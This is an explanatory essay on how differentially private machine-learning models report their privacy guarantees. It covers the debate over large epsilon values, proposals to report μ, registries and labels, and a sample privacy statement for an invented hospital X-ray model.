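Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of DP, criticised Apple's daily epsilon values in 2017 as too large to reassure anyone. In 2021 Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues argued that people were misusing DP by relaxing it until little of the original guarantee was left. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues made a similar case about machine learning in 2022. They described guarantees at very large epsilons as "DP in the name only", as Ponomareva and colleagues report, and found that ordinary training techniques sometimes protected against membership attacks about as well as DP, without the extra computation. One such technique is dropout, which switches off random parts of a model during training.

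Cyffers replies that choosing an epsilon is difficult because of privacy itself, since any honest measure of risk depends on the context. Nobody can say what accuracy a classifier needs without knowing its purpose, yet researchers still measure accuracy. DP also has properties that the alternatives often lack, such as letting a developer calculate the combined epsilon of several releases. By contrast, a dataset is *k*-anonymous if each person in it shares their identifying traits with at least *k* − 1 others, but two such releases of the same data can together single someone out, and the definition doesn't limit how much privacy is lost.

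Cyffers also thinks critics of DP apply an unequal burden of proof. People assume an alternative works until someone breaks it, and sometimes even afterwards. InstaHide, a method that disguises training images by mixing them, still had supporters after researchers showed how to reconstruct the images. Cyffers wants anyone who claims privacy without DP to justify the claim first.

The defenders' strongest argument is that DP limits every possible attack, including those not yet invented. It does, but the limit can be too loose to matter. The argument is convincing for De and colleagues' model if readers can see the full trade-off curve and not just the published epsilon and delta. At an epsilon of a billion, the limit rules out almost nothing, so the only evidence of protection comes from experiments.

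The critics' evidence on dropout and similar techniques may also be weak, because Aerni and colleagues found that heuristic defences did much worse than DP-SGD when audits focused on the most exposed records.

The two sides agree that a high epsilon does not by itself justify calling the training private. Cyffers treats Apple's first deployment as an example of "privacy-washing", and advises developers who can reach only a high epsilon to use the algorithm without claiming full privacy. Ponomareva and colleagues say that an epsilon above 10 is not enough on its own to show that data are anonymous.

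The critics and Cyffers disagree about what to do when a small epsilon is out of reach. The critics doubt that such a weak guarantee is worth the lost accuracy and extra computation. Cyffers would keep using the algorithm while looking for a better one, and use epsilon to measure progress. If every algorithm needs a high epsilon, the task itself may conflict with privacy. For example, a model that predicts which advert someone will click has to learn what that person may want to keep private.

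Cyffers also warns that pressure for small values rewards misleading accounting. A developer can lower epsilon by protecting only the labels, by moving sensitive data into a "public" pretraining set, or by assuming that people trust more of the parties that handle their data. If *n* people each add Gaussian noise to their own contribution, the epsilon against someone who sees only the total is smaller by a factor of about √*n* than the epsilon against a server that sees each contribution. With 10,000 people, an epsilon of 8 against the server becomes about 0.08 against everyone else, although the noise is the same. The smaller figure is correct, but it doesn't apply to the company that runs the server.

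### What developers should publish

Gomez and colleagues want developers to report μ instead of epsilon. They argue that a good summary should use only one or two numbers, that a larger number should always mean less privacy, and that the summary should describe common algorithms accurately. When two guarantees have different deltas, the one with the larger epsilon isn't always less private, and a full trade-off curve can't be reported in one or two numbers.

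The ρ that Daly and colleagues report does not meet the third criterion. For De and colleagues' run, ρ alone understates an attacker's probability of error by up to 21.8 percentage points. That is no better than the published epsilon and delta, and far worse than μ. A reader can convert ρ to μ, but only if the developer states that the noise is Gaussian.

A developer can calculate μ in seconds with free software. If μ fits the trade-off curve poorly, Gomez and colleagues recommend publishing a table of the curve or the tightest other guarantee available, along with epsilon at a fixed delta.

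Cyffers proposes calculating with measures such as μ and converting the result to epsilon and delta for publication. Nearly every variant of DP converts to that form, and Cyffers argues that only the order of magnitude matters. But the order of magnitude can mislead, because De and colleagues' model has the same epsilon as a survey that reveals almost everyone's answer. Publishing μ alongside epsilon and delta takes no extra work and lets readers compare a model with older results.

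Privacy guarantees would be easier to compare if organisations reported them in a shared format. In 2019 Dwork, Kohli and Mulligan proposed a public registry where organisations would disclose their epsilons and how they chose them, and OpenDP now hosts a registry of deployments. A registry can show that one company's guarantee covers all of a person's data while another's covers only a day of it, but it can't show that either company's code is correct.

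Another proposal, *Differential Privacy Deployment Facts*, is a label like the nutrition facts on food packaging. It lists and briefly explains epsilon, delta, the unit, the noise, the clipping norm and whom people have to trust. The sample label shows that a long list can be confusing. It gives an epsilon of 2 at a delta of 10<sup>−7</sup> and a ρ of 3.85, but for Gaussian noise that ρ would correspond to an epsilon of about 18. It also combines Laplace noise with DP-SGD settings. The numbers are only placeholders, but a real label with such a mismatch would leave readers unsure which guarantee applied.

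Ponomareva and colleagues offer the most complete reporting checklist. It includes what the algorithm releases, which uses of the data the guarantee covers, and whether training matched the assumptions used in the privacy accounting. If the privacy accounting is based on Poisson sampling but the developer shuffled the data, they recommend also publishing a guarantee calculated without the privacy benefit of random sampling.

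### A sample privacy statement

The left column below combines these proposals into a statement for an invented hospital model, and the right column explains each item. The model has the same training settings as De and colleagues' CIFAR-10 run, so the figures calculated for that run also apply here.

| Statement | Why it is there |
|---|---|
| The hospital holds the original X-rays and added the noise during training. | Patients must trust the hospital to guard the scans and run the program correctly. |
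| The guarantee covers the 50,000 patients whose X-rays we used for fine-tuning. It does not cover the public images we used for pretraining. | Without this, readers might assume that the guarantee covers everyone in the training data. |
| The unit of privacy is one patient. We used one X-ray from each. | If the unit were an X-ray, patients with many X-rays would have weaker protection. |
| Neighbouring datasets differ by replacing one patient's X-ray with a blank. | Replace-one would make the same epsilon a stronger promise. With blanks, both datasets have the same size, so dividing by the expected batch size reveals nothing. |
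| Epsilon is 8.3 at a delta of one in a million. | Readers can compare the pair with other published values. This delta is a twentieth of one divided by the number of patients. |
| μ is 1.57. An attacker who wrongly flags 1 percent of non-members can detect at most 22 percent of members. For a yes-or-no fact, a 50 percent guess could become 94 percent certain. | The attack rates put the guarantee in terms that patients and regulators can use. They also show that short secrets remain exposed. |
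| Each X-ray entered each batch independently with probability 0.328. Training took 2,000 steps with a noise multiplier of 9.4. | Anyone can recalculate epsilon from these figures. If the hospital had shuffled the X-rays, the guarantee it could prove without credit for sampling would have an epsilon of about 16. |
| We calculated epsilon with a privacy loss distribution accountant. | A less precise accountant would give a higher epsilon for the same model. |
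| We chose all the settings using public X-rays. | Trials on the patients' X-rays would have added to the privacy loss. |
| We are releasing only the final model, but the guarantee also covers every intermediate version. | The hospital could publish the intermediate versions later without changing epsilon. |
| If we use these X-rays again, we will publish the combined epsilon. | Separate figures for each model would hide the growing total. |
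| Our code is public. An audit at a claimed epsilon of 1 found no violation. | Outsiders can look for mistakes in the code. Auditing at a small epsilon makes errors in the noise easier to detect, though passing doesn't prove that the code is correct. |
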